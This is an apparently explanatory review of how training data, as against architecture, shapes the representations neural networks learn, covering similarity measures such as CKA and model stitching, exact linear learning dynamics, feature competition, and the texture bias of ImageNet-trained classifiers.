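# How training data shapes the representations neural networks learn

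## What does it mean for data, rather than architecture, to determine a representation?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It works in layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives, using adjustable values called weights, and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights slightly, example by example, until the outputs are right. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are called activations, and their pattern for a given input is the network's representation of that input.

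One trained network may represent two photographs of dogs almost identically and a photograph of a lorry very differently. Another may represent a brown dog as more similar to a brown sofa than to a dog of another colour. These differences affect what people can use a network for, how it fails on unfamiliar inputs, and how well it serves as a model of the brain. The network's architecture, training objective and training examples all contribute to them. The subject here is how much the examples determine on their own.

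*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) defines a representation as a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\mathbb{R}^n$ that assigns a vector of $n$ numbers to each input. Each layer of a network has its own function. Given a thousand photographs, a layer returns a thousand points in $n$-dimensional space. The distances and angles among those points are the geometry of the representation.

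Suppose a phone app names plants from photographs. Its architecture is the network structure its makers chose before training. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, while a transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets information pass between all of them. The app's objective is the quantity that training optimises. The makers might reward the correct species name, or they might reward matching each photograph to the caption a gardener wrote for it, which is how CLIP models are trained. The training distribution is the kinds of photographs used in training and their proportions. If nine in ten show summer flowers in close-up, the app may represent bare winter twigs of different species almost identically.

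Data determines a representation to the extent that changing the training data changes the representation when the architecture and objective are fixed, and changing the architecture has little effect when the data are fixed. This extent can differ from layer to layer.

### Size, composition and labels

Data can differ in size (the number of examples), composition (the training distribution, or mix of kinds of examples), and labels (the answers attached to the examples), and each can change separately. The makers of the plant app could collect ten times as many photographs in the same mix, keep the number the same but include more winter twigs, or keep every photograph and label it by genus instead of species.

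Labels are the easiest to isolate because the images can stay the same. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) built a set of images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. This let them train one network to name the shape (8 classes) and another to name the digit (10 classes) on the same images, or train both to name all three attributes at once (800 classes). In a separate experiment, they fixed the classes and varied the proportion of individual examples that two training sets shared. Greater overlap in either labels or examples went with more similar representations. As the second experiment illustrates, two networks can see the same kinds of pictures in the same proportions without having any individual picture in common.

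In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested the effect of a dataset's composition by training small networks to report several properties of an input, some present in half of the examples and others in a tenth. When two properties were equally difficult, the rarer one accounted for less of the variation in the network's activations. In practice, a dataset's size and composition tend to change together, because a larger scrape of the internet usually contains more kinds of content.

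### One property or the whole geometry

A researcher can ask about a single property of a representation, such as whether it responds to an object's shape. Some of these properties show up in behaviour. One example is effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what its standard accuracy predicts. A researcher can also ask about the whole geometry of a representation, such as whether two networks arrange the same ten thousand photographs in the same way.

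The geometry of a network's representations can be a poor guide to what the network computes. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. By the end of training, the network got both right every time on examples it had not seen. Yet the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. Plotted along their two directions of greatest variance, the activations fell into two clusters sorted entirely by the easy property, with the hard one barely visible. Anyone looking only at the geometry would have concluded that the network did something very simple. So a change in training data could rearrange the geometry without changing what the network can do, or add an ability while barely changing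 the geometry.

### Measuring a representation

A linear probe tests a representation for one property. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) take the activations $h_k$ of layer $k$ in a trained network and train a separate linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k+b)$, to predict a label from them. Training the probe does not change the network, which is why they compare probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, probe error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

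A probe can find a property in a network's representation that training did not put there. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network, with random weights, already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. That network had seen no data, so measuring the effect of training requires comparing the probe's results on the trained network with its results on the untrained one.

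For whole geometries the most common measure is linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into the comparison of networks. Show the same $n$ inputs to both networks. Write the activations of the first as a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and those of the second as $Y$. Subtract each column's mean. Then

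$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, but it equals something more useful. Take every pair of inputs, multiply their similarity in the first network by their similarity in the second, and add up the products. The total is large when the pairs that are alike in one network are also alike in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Since only similarities between inputs count, the two networks can have different numbers of neurons, and rotating all the points together or enlarging them uniformly leaves the score unchanged.

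Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. This was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with the older methods based on canonical correlation.

A known weakness of CKA is that it weights each direction by the variance along it, so the hard property in the 32-input network would hardly register. CKA can also fall when no information has been lost. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) points out that this happens when a thousand columns of random noise are appended to a representation and the result is compared with the original.

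Mutual kNN looks only at close neighbours. Huh and colleagues preferred it for testing their hypothesis that capable models are converging on one shared representation, because CKA had shown them only a weak trend, and because they doubted that the exact distance between an orange and Bill Gates was worth matching. For each input, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, count the names on both lists, and divide by $k$. With $k=2$, suppose input A has neighbours {B, C} in one network and {B, D} in the other. They share only B, so A scores 1/2, or 0.5. The mutual kNN score is the average over all inputs:

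$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_1(i)\cap S_2(i)|}{k}$$

where $S_1(i)$ and $S_2(i)$ are the two neighbour lists of input $i$.

If two unrelated networks each pick an input's $k$ nearest neighbours from $n$ candidates, they will share a fraction of about $k/n$ by chance. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, calculate that this is roughly 0.0098 for the usual setting of $k=10$ and $n=1024$. With a million inputs it is 0.00001. The measured score also depends on $n$. For one vision model and one language model, compared on pictures and their captions, they measured 0.135 among 1,024 pairs and 0.008 among 15 million. With few candidates, two networks can agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. A mutual kNN score is therefore hard to interpret unless $k$ and $n$ are reported with it.

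Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Bansal and colleagues, extending a 2015 method of Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, take the early layers of network B and the late layers of network A, freeze both, and train one simple linear layer to join them. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus A's own error. A penalty near zero means that A's late layers work about as well with B's early layers as with A's own. A negative penalty means that they work better with B's, a distinction that CKA and mutual kNN can't make because they are symmetric. Early layers with random weights give a high penalty, especially when the join is deep in the network, which suggests that the joining layer alone does not account for low penalties.

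Stitching and CKA can give different results for the same pair of networks. Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained with labels to one trained without them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. So the geometries differed, greatly at some layers, but a linear map could still translate the information needed for the task.

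They also used stitching to test the effects of labels and dataset size separately. With the images unchanged, they replaced CIFAR-10's ten labels with two (animal or object), or made some or all of the labels random. An ordinary network still worked as well with the first half of these networks' layers as with its own, except when every label was random. They then kept the original labels and varied the number of images from 5,000 to 25,000. The first few layers were about equally good at every size, while the middle layers got much worse with fewer images.

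The encoding score compares a network with a brain. People look at images in a scanner while researchers record the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. The researchers fit a linear map from the network's activations to each voxel's response and test it on images left out of the fitting. In *Brain hierarchy score*, the map is a regularised regression from 500 units of a layer, and the score is the correlation between predicted and observed responses across 50 test images. Other datasets are far larger, and *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* describes maps fitted on 9,000 images per person.

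The encoding score is more forgiving than CKA because the fitted map can stretch some directions of the activations and shrink others. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks whose activations spread over more dimensions tended to predict brain responses better. New training data might therefore raise the score by spreading the activations out, even if the network has learned nothing specifically brain-like.

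All five measures depend on the test inputs as well as the network. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a measured representation as a combination of the trained model and the data fed into it afterwards. Two networks might have similar representations of animal photographs but different representations of X-rays.

### Confounds and controlled comparisons

Scoring a few dozen published models on these measures can show which characteristics go with which scores, but not which characteristics cause them. Published models differ in many respects at once, so an effect that seems to come from the data might come from a confound, a second factor that varies along with the one under study.

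Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in both architecture and training data. Seventeen were transformers trained on large collections such as ImageNet-21k or CLIP's captioned images. Another 49 were ResNet-18s, small convolutional networks, most of them trained on various realistic and synthetic image sets. The two groups differ in architecture, model size, objective and data all at once. This does not weaken the paper's claim that strong models resemble each other, but it means that the full set cannot show why they do. The 49 ResNet-18s alone are much more informative about data, because they share an architecture and an objective but were trained on different images.

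Regression across many models can partly separate the effect of data from that of architecture. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, scored published models on how closely their representations of four-sided shapes matched human judgements. They then fitted a regression with dataset size, parameter count, architecture and training method as predictors. Scrambling dataset size lowered the regression's $R^2$, the share of variance explained, by 0.84, compared with 0.23 for architecture and 0.03 for parameter count. But bigger models also tended to have bigger datasets (a correlation of 0.32), which Pajot and colleagues say makes the two hard to separate. I think the composition of the data is another confound, and the regression has no predictor for it. The largest dataset, LAION-2B, is a scrape of captioned web images,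 while the smallest, ImageNet-1k, is a curated set of photographs in a thousand categories.

A controlled comparison avoids the problem by training models specifically for the comparison. The researcher isolates the effect of data composition by changing only the mix of examples and fixing their number, the architecture, the objective, the optimiser and the length of training. The same approach works for the other factors. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* uses networks with the same architecture, images and optimisation that differ only in the task they learned. In *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) varied the architecture instead and trained every network from scratch so that no earlier training set could affect the comparison.

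Random starting weights also affect representations, so two networks trained in the same way on the same data do not learn identical ones. A difference between representations learned from two datasets can be attributed to the data only if it exceeds the difference between repeated runs on the same dataset. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* therefore uses ten copies of each network, each trained from a different random start.

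When two datasets differ in size, a researcher can give both networks the same number of passes through their data or the same number of weight updates, but not both. Either choice is valid, but they are different experiments. If one dataset has a tenth of the images of the other, equal passes give the network trained on it a tenth of the weight updates, while equal updates mean it sees each image ten times as often.

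### Why the range of variation matters

Even a perfectly controlled study that finds "data matters more than architecture" has found it for particular datasets and particular architectures. A toy model shows why. Suppose a score depends on a data factor $D$ and an architecture factor $A$, independent of each other, as $bD+cA$. The share of the variation in scores that comes from data is

$$\frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)+c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)}$$

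If the two terms are equal, data accounts for 50% of the variance. If a second team uses the same architectures but datasets that are twice as spread out, $\mathrm{Var}(D)$ quadruples and data accounts for 80%, even though the actual effects, $b$ and $c$, have not changed. In real networks the effect of data may also depend on the architecture, in which case no single split exists.

In the study of four-sided shapes, transformers had a modest advantage over convolutional networks across the full set of models. When Pajot and colleagues kept only the transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, architecture no longer significantly predicted the score. The narrower range of architectures may be only part of the explanation, because a smaller set of models also makes any effect harder to detect.

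A study can also compare too narrow a range of data. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) measured how far the dimensions of one model's representation recur in other models. Seven CLIP models with the same architecture and objective, but different web datasets, had similar scores. This doesn't show that data hardly matters, because all seven datasets were huge collections of captioned images from the internet. They also found no significant effect of architecture across 64 models trained on ImageNet-1k, but the range of architectures was narrow as well. Most were convolutional networks or transformers, and all were designs that people kept because they work well on photographs.

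## How does the make-up of a dataset decide which features a network learns?

A feature is a property of an input that a network can represent, such as the colour of an object or the presence of a word in a sentence. Most datasets contain far more features than a task requires, and several of them may predict the same answer. Whether a network learns a feature, and how strongly it represents it, depends on how common the feature is, how well it predicts the answer and how hard it is to compute. The learning process has an exact mathematical solution for one very simple kind of network.

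### A network simple enough to solve

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analysed a network that multiplies its input $x$ by two weight matrices in turn, giving the output $W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute anything this network computes, but the two-matrix network learns very differently.

Suppose the network must learn the properties of four kinds of bird and a stone. Each of the five has its own input unit, which is 1 for that thing and 0 otherwise. There are five outputs: four properties that all the birds share (feathers, wings, a beak, laying eggs) and one that only the stone has (being a mineral). Adding up $yx^\top$ over the examples, where $y$ is the correct output, gives a table of which properties go with which things. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this table into modes:

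$$\sum_\mu y^\mu x^{\mu\top}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,p_\alpha q_\alpha^{\top}$$

Each mode links a pattern across the inputs, $q_\alpha$, to a pattern across the outputs, $p_\alpha$, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the link. Here, one mode links the four birds to their four shared properties, with $s=4$, and the other links the stone to its single property, with $s=1$.

Write $a$ for the strength of the weights that carry a mode from the input to the hidden layer, $b$ for the strength of the weights that carry it on to the output, and $u=ab$ for the strength of the mode in the network as a whole. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that most reduces the squared error, gives

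$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=b(s-ab),\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}=a(s-ab)$$

where $t$ counts passes through the data and $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. If $a=b$, the product rule combines these into

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

The factor $s-u$ is the remaining error. The factor $u$ appears because each layer's update is proportional to the other layer's weights, so a mode that starts near zero grows very slowly at first. Its strength follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at $s$.

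This solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, and that the learning rate is small enough to treat time as continuous. It also assumes that the starting weights are small, equally strong in both layers and arranged so that the modes do not interfere. Random starting weights break that last condition, but Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that the solution was a good approximation anyway. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network on the same task, though they expect the match to depend on the task.

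Integrating the equation gives the time a mode needs to reach half its final strength from a starting value $u_0$:

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

Starting from $u_0=0.01$, the bird mode takes $\frac{\tau}{8}\ln 399\approx 0.75\tau$ to reach half its final strength, and the stone mode takes $\frac{\tau}{2}\ln 99\approx 2.30\tau$. The bird mode is 99% learned at about $1.32\tau$, when the stone mode has reached only 12% of its final strength. If training stopped then, the network would predict the birds' properties well and the stone's badly, even though it had seen the stone as often as each bird.

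This order depends on the network's depth as well as the data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that a network with only one matrix of weights learns all its modes at about the same time. With the numbers above, both modes would be half learned at roughly $0.69\tau$. The data determine how strong each mode is, but it takes a second layer to turn a difference in strength into a large difference in timing.

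They also derive that a mode of strength $u$ contributes hidden-layer activations proportional to $\sqrt{u}$, so its total squared activation is $s$ once training is complete. In the example, this total is 4 for the bird mode and 1 for the stone mode. The network has learned both modes perfectly, but the bird mode takes up four times as much of the representation as the stone mode.

### How frequency changes the strength of a mode

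Adding more kinds of bird to the dataset strengthens the bird mode. If $n$ kinds share the same four properties, the singular value $s$ is $2\sqrt{n}$. Sixteen kinds instead of four would double $s$ to 8 and cut the half-learning time to about $0.42\tau$.

In noisy data, a category can be too small for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues consider $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, within a larger set of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. The network learns the category only if

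$$\mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}>1$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the shared properties are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 properties scores 0.71 and is lost in the noise.

Repeating the same examples more often has a slightly different effect. It raises $s$, but it also makes the corresponding input stronger, which breaks the assumption of equally strong inputs. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solve this case. If a skill appears in a fraction $f$ of the examples and its target strength is $S$, then its correlation with the output is $fS$, and its strength $u$ obeys

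$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2f\,u(S-u)$$

How often a skill appears in the data now affects only how fast the network learns it. A skill that appears in 10% of examples takes five times as long to learn as one that appears in 50%, but eventually becomes just as strong.

Nam and colleagues tested this on an ordinary nonlinear network with two layers. It had to learn five tasks, the most common of which appeared about 13 times as often as the rarest. Each task was a parity problem, which asks whether the sum of a few particular input bits is odd. The network learned more slowly than the formula predicted, because it first had to learn which bits mattered. They measured this delay on a network with a single task and used it to correct the formula. The corrected formula predicted when the network would learn each of the five tasks.

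The linear theory cannot account for parity. On random bits, the parity of several bits has no correlation with any one of them, so its singular value is zero and a linear network never learns it. The theory explains why networks learn common features first, but it does little to explain why they learn a feature that requires a complicated calculation later than a simple one.

### When features compete to predict the same label

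Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied competition between features by building datasets in which they controlled every feature. Their Trifeature dataset has 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Every combination is equally common, so they could choose subsets in which two features were correlated as strongly as they wanted. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of the features, then used linear probes to test how well the upper layers represented all three.

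Even before training, the probes could recover all three features better than chance. Colour was the easiest, then shape, then texture. Training a network to name one feature made that feature easier to recover, unless the probes already recovered it perfectly. It also made the other two features harder to recover than before training.

When colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly, training made colour almost perfectly recoverable from the network, but in some layers of AlexNet it made shape harder to recover than before. When shape and texture each predicted the label perfectly, the network favoured shape, although classifiers trained on ordinary photographs often rely on texture. In both cases, the network favoured the feature that had been easier to recover before training.

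An easier feature can suppress a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer network 32 binary inputs. Half encoded an easy feature that a single layer could extract, and the other half encoded a hard one that required a parity calculation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

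They also compared whole representations with representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently each network represents every pair of images and then correlates those differences across two networks. Networks trained to name different features were less similar to each other than to an untrained network. The correlation was 0.62 between two networks trained on shape, 0.41 between two trained on texture, and 0.62 between two untrained networks. The trained networks had learned from the same kind of images, so the labels alone made their representations differ. Architecture and layer made little difference by comparison.

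Later work suggests that suppression depends partly on the amount of data. Hermann and Lampinen used only 256 training examples in their experiment with binary inputs. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a plain feed-forward network and a transformer on datasets with two parity features that differed in difficulty and reliability. With at least 80,000 examples, both networks learned to use the better feature in every case.

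*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of switch. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, including the description of the rule that predicts them. A more complicated rule takes more bits to describe, but those bits are counted only once, while a more accurate rule saves a little on every example. Going from 80% to 90% accuracy saves about 0.25 bits per label. With 256 examples, that adds up to about 65 bits, so the more complicated rule is worth adopting only if its description is less than 65 bits longer. With 80,000 examples, the limit rises to about 20,000 bits.

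More data does not always help a network learn the more reliable feature. Paren also built datasets with one perfectly reliable feature and five easy ones that each matched the label only 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the reliable feature if it spanned ten or more bits, even though a 16-bit feature on its own had been learnable from the same number of examples. Competition from the weak features was probably not the only obstacle, since they also added as many as 30 input bits that the network had to search through. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the feed-forward network improved, but the transformer often did worse.

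A network can also represent a feature that has no visible effect on its answers. In a 2020 experiment, Shah and colleagues joined an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the top-ranked components of networks trained on this task nevertheless respond to the photograph.

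The training algorithm also affects which features a network learns. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that makes every component of a weight update equally large. In a linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns all the modes at the same speed, so the weak ones finish first. They also trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also revealed the digit. The network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel and less on the digit's shape than one trained on the same data with gradient descent. But Muon does not always favour shortcuts. When the pixel was made brighter, the network trained with Muon did better on digits without it.

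### When the network needs every feature

In all these experiments, a network could neglect one feature because another did the same job. Lampinen and colleagues instead gave each feature its own output, so the network had to learn them all. As the previous section described, the easy feature still dominated the last layer before the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

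The order of learning is one cause of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap shrank but did not close. The linear theory does not account for this effect, because a mode's final share there depends only on $s$, not on when the network learned it.

Another cause is that a network can represent a hard feature in more ways. It can calculate a parity through several intermediate steps, each of which leaves a different pattern in the activations. The hard feature depended on four binary inputs, so the researchers measured how much variance all sixteen combinations of those inputs accounted for together, instead of counting only the final answer. With this measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that had learned both features at once.

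Rarer features took up less variance than equally difficult common ones, even when the network learned both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates and so are learned earlier, which fits the linear theory. But part of the difference could come from how variance depends on frequency. If a feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount whenever it is present, the variance it produces is proportional to $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of examples that contain it. This is 0.25 for a feature present in half of the examples and 0.09 for one present in a tenth, so the same shift would produce almost three times as much variance for the more common feature.

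Frequency might explain some of the apparent preference for simple features. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, raises the possibility that networks learn whatever patterns occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns happen to be common in natural data. The experiments with binary inputs are evidence against this idea, because the easy and hard features were equally common. They do not rule it out, however, because each of the sixteen combinations behind the hard feature was much rarer than a single input being 1.

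The general pattern also held in transformers, where features that appeared earlier in the network's output took up more variance. The pattern has exceptions. ResNets trained on images of single objects gave the most variance to shape, even though they learned colour first, while convolutional networks without a ResNet's shortcut connections between layers gave more to colour. When the images contained more objects and there were fewer possible answers, ResNets also gave more variance to colour than to shape. Feed-forward networks ended up giving slightly more variance to the hard feature when trained with the popular Adam optimiser and a moderate amount of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

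The order in which examples arrive can also affect which features a network learns. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks that saw a highly predictive texture early in training often failed later, when texture and object disagreed. Making the texture less predictive at the start reduced the problem, but it quickly returned with further training on data where the texture shortcut was common. A dataset's overall mix of examples can therefore be a poor guide to what a network learns if that mix changes during training.

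### Variance is not importance

Many methods for analyzing a representation, such as plotting its main directions of variance or computing a similarity score like CKA, emphasize the features that vary most. Researchers then treat those features as the ones that matter. This can mislead, as the two-layer linear network shows. Multiplying the stone mode's hidden activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten leaves every output unchanged, but raises the mode's total squared activation from 1 to 100, compared with 4 for the birds.

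Training from small weights does not normally produce such lopsided networks, and there can be good reasons to avoid them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. Networks that must also tolerate random noise in their weights have much less freedom and need representations specific to the task. The amount of variance a feature occupies can therefore give some indication of how a network was trained and how robust it is, but it does not measure how much the output depends on that feature.

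Lampinen and colleagues checked this by changing the activations of a trained network. Shifting them along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input, without changing its answers about the hard feature. A smaller shift along the hard feature's direction reversed every answer about the hard feature and none about the easy one. So each direction controlled its own answer, despite the large difference in variance. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still answered perfectly about the easy feature but did no better than guessing on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better.

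Similar gaps appear in language models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies a model choosing which name should complete a sentence, and breaks its activations into many features. The ten largest features explain 84% of the variance, while the fifteen that the paper identifies as carrying information about the names explain only 30.7%. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) proposes a measure that picks out the factors a network's computation is organised around, instead of the directions in which its activations vary most.

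The variance each feature explains in a representation affects what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of existing representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly reliable, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. An imbalance learned from one dataset can therefore influence what a model learns from another, even if the second favours neither feature.

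The same imbalance complicates comparisons between networks. In some cases, two networks that had both learned parity features looked less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only simple features. Two models trained on different data could also score as very similar because they share a few easy, common features, even though they differ in rarer, harder ones that barely affect the score.

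## Do image classifiers rely on texture because of their training images?

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both predict the label "cat". A network that learned only one could still label the photograph correctly, so we can't tell from its accuracy on ordinary photographs which one it uses. When several features predict the same answer, networks favour those that are common or easy to compute, as the previous section described. For image classifiers, the best-studied case is the choice between shape and texture.

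### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday categories. They included only photographs that four convolutional networks all classified correctly, so the networks could recognise each cue on its own. Of the 1,280 resulting images, 1,200 had a shape and a texture from different categories.

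A network's shape bias is the share of shape answers among its shape and texture answers:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture's category for 600 and some other category for 450. Its shape bias is 150/750, or 20%, because only the shape and texture answers count.

Ten people took the same test, seeing each image for a fraction of a second and then clicking on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. A separate group of people, told to ignore shape and answer with the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

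### The same network trained on repainted photographs

Convolutional networks build their representations from small filters, which might explain a preference for local detail. To test whether the architecture is responsible, Geirhos and colleagues kept it the same and changed the training images. They used a style-transfer algorithm to redraw every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. The large outlines mostly survive, but the surface patterns no longer predict the label. The test images came from a different algorithm, which reduces the risk that a network would score well just by learning the quirks of one style-transfer method.

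They used BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that can use only small patches of an image, to check that the repainting had made texture much less useful for classification. With patches 9 pixels wide, a BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained on Stylized-ImageNet instead, it did so for only 10% of the repainted photographs.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ImageNet. The two networks had the same architecture and labels, so convolution does not force a network to prefer texture. Shape is harder to learn, and training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage it. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, had a texture bias similar to that of the ImageNet-trained network.

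The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet started from weights already trained on ImageNet. This hardly affects the conclusion about shape bias, because 60 passes through repainted images still reversed a preference learned from photographs, with no change in architecture. It matters more for whether shape features transfer better than texture features. The stylized network had the right label in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the ImageNet network did so for 16.4% of repainted ones, but the stylized network's earlier training on photographs may explain part of that gap.

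The effect on robustness was less clear-cut. Geirhos and colleagues compared four ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs:

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 |
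| Both together, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Training on Stylized-ImageNet alone left the average error on ImageNet-C almost unchanged. The network had a lower error than the ImageNet-trained network on Gaussian noise (71.2 versus 79.8) but a higher one on out-of-focus blur (88.8 versus 74.7). In a separate set of distortion tests, it did better on nearly everything except blur. The clear improvement on ImageNet-C came from training on a mix of repainted and ordinary images, so the variety of the training set may have mattered as much as the bias toward shape.

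### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Training on paintings is an extreme intervention, and it doesn't show which part of ordinary training produces the texture bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn. They used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form the outline of a large letter. The large letter represents shape and the small ones represent texture, and naming either is equally solvable. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn the large letter than the small ones.

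Hermann and colleagues then trained networks on ImageNet with different augmentations, which are random changes to each image during training. Augmentation alters the training distribution because the network sees altered copies instead of the original images. Standard practice is to crop a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and resize it. A small crop of a dog may show its fur but not its outline. When they cropped around the centre instead, shape bias rose in all four networks tested, including from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50.

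Other augmentations make texture less reliable and leave outlines largely intact. With random crops, distorting the colours of half the training images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%. Blur raised it to 25.2%, and random noise to 30.7%. The effects added up:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
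| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + augmentation applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network gave the shape's category for 38.3% of the test images, up from 11.7%, so it had become better at recognising shape as well as worse at recognising texture. It also named 30.5% of hand-drawn sketches correctly, compared with 22.4% for the baseline, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was more than five percentage points lower.

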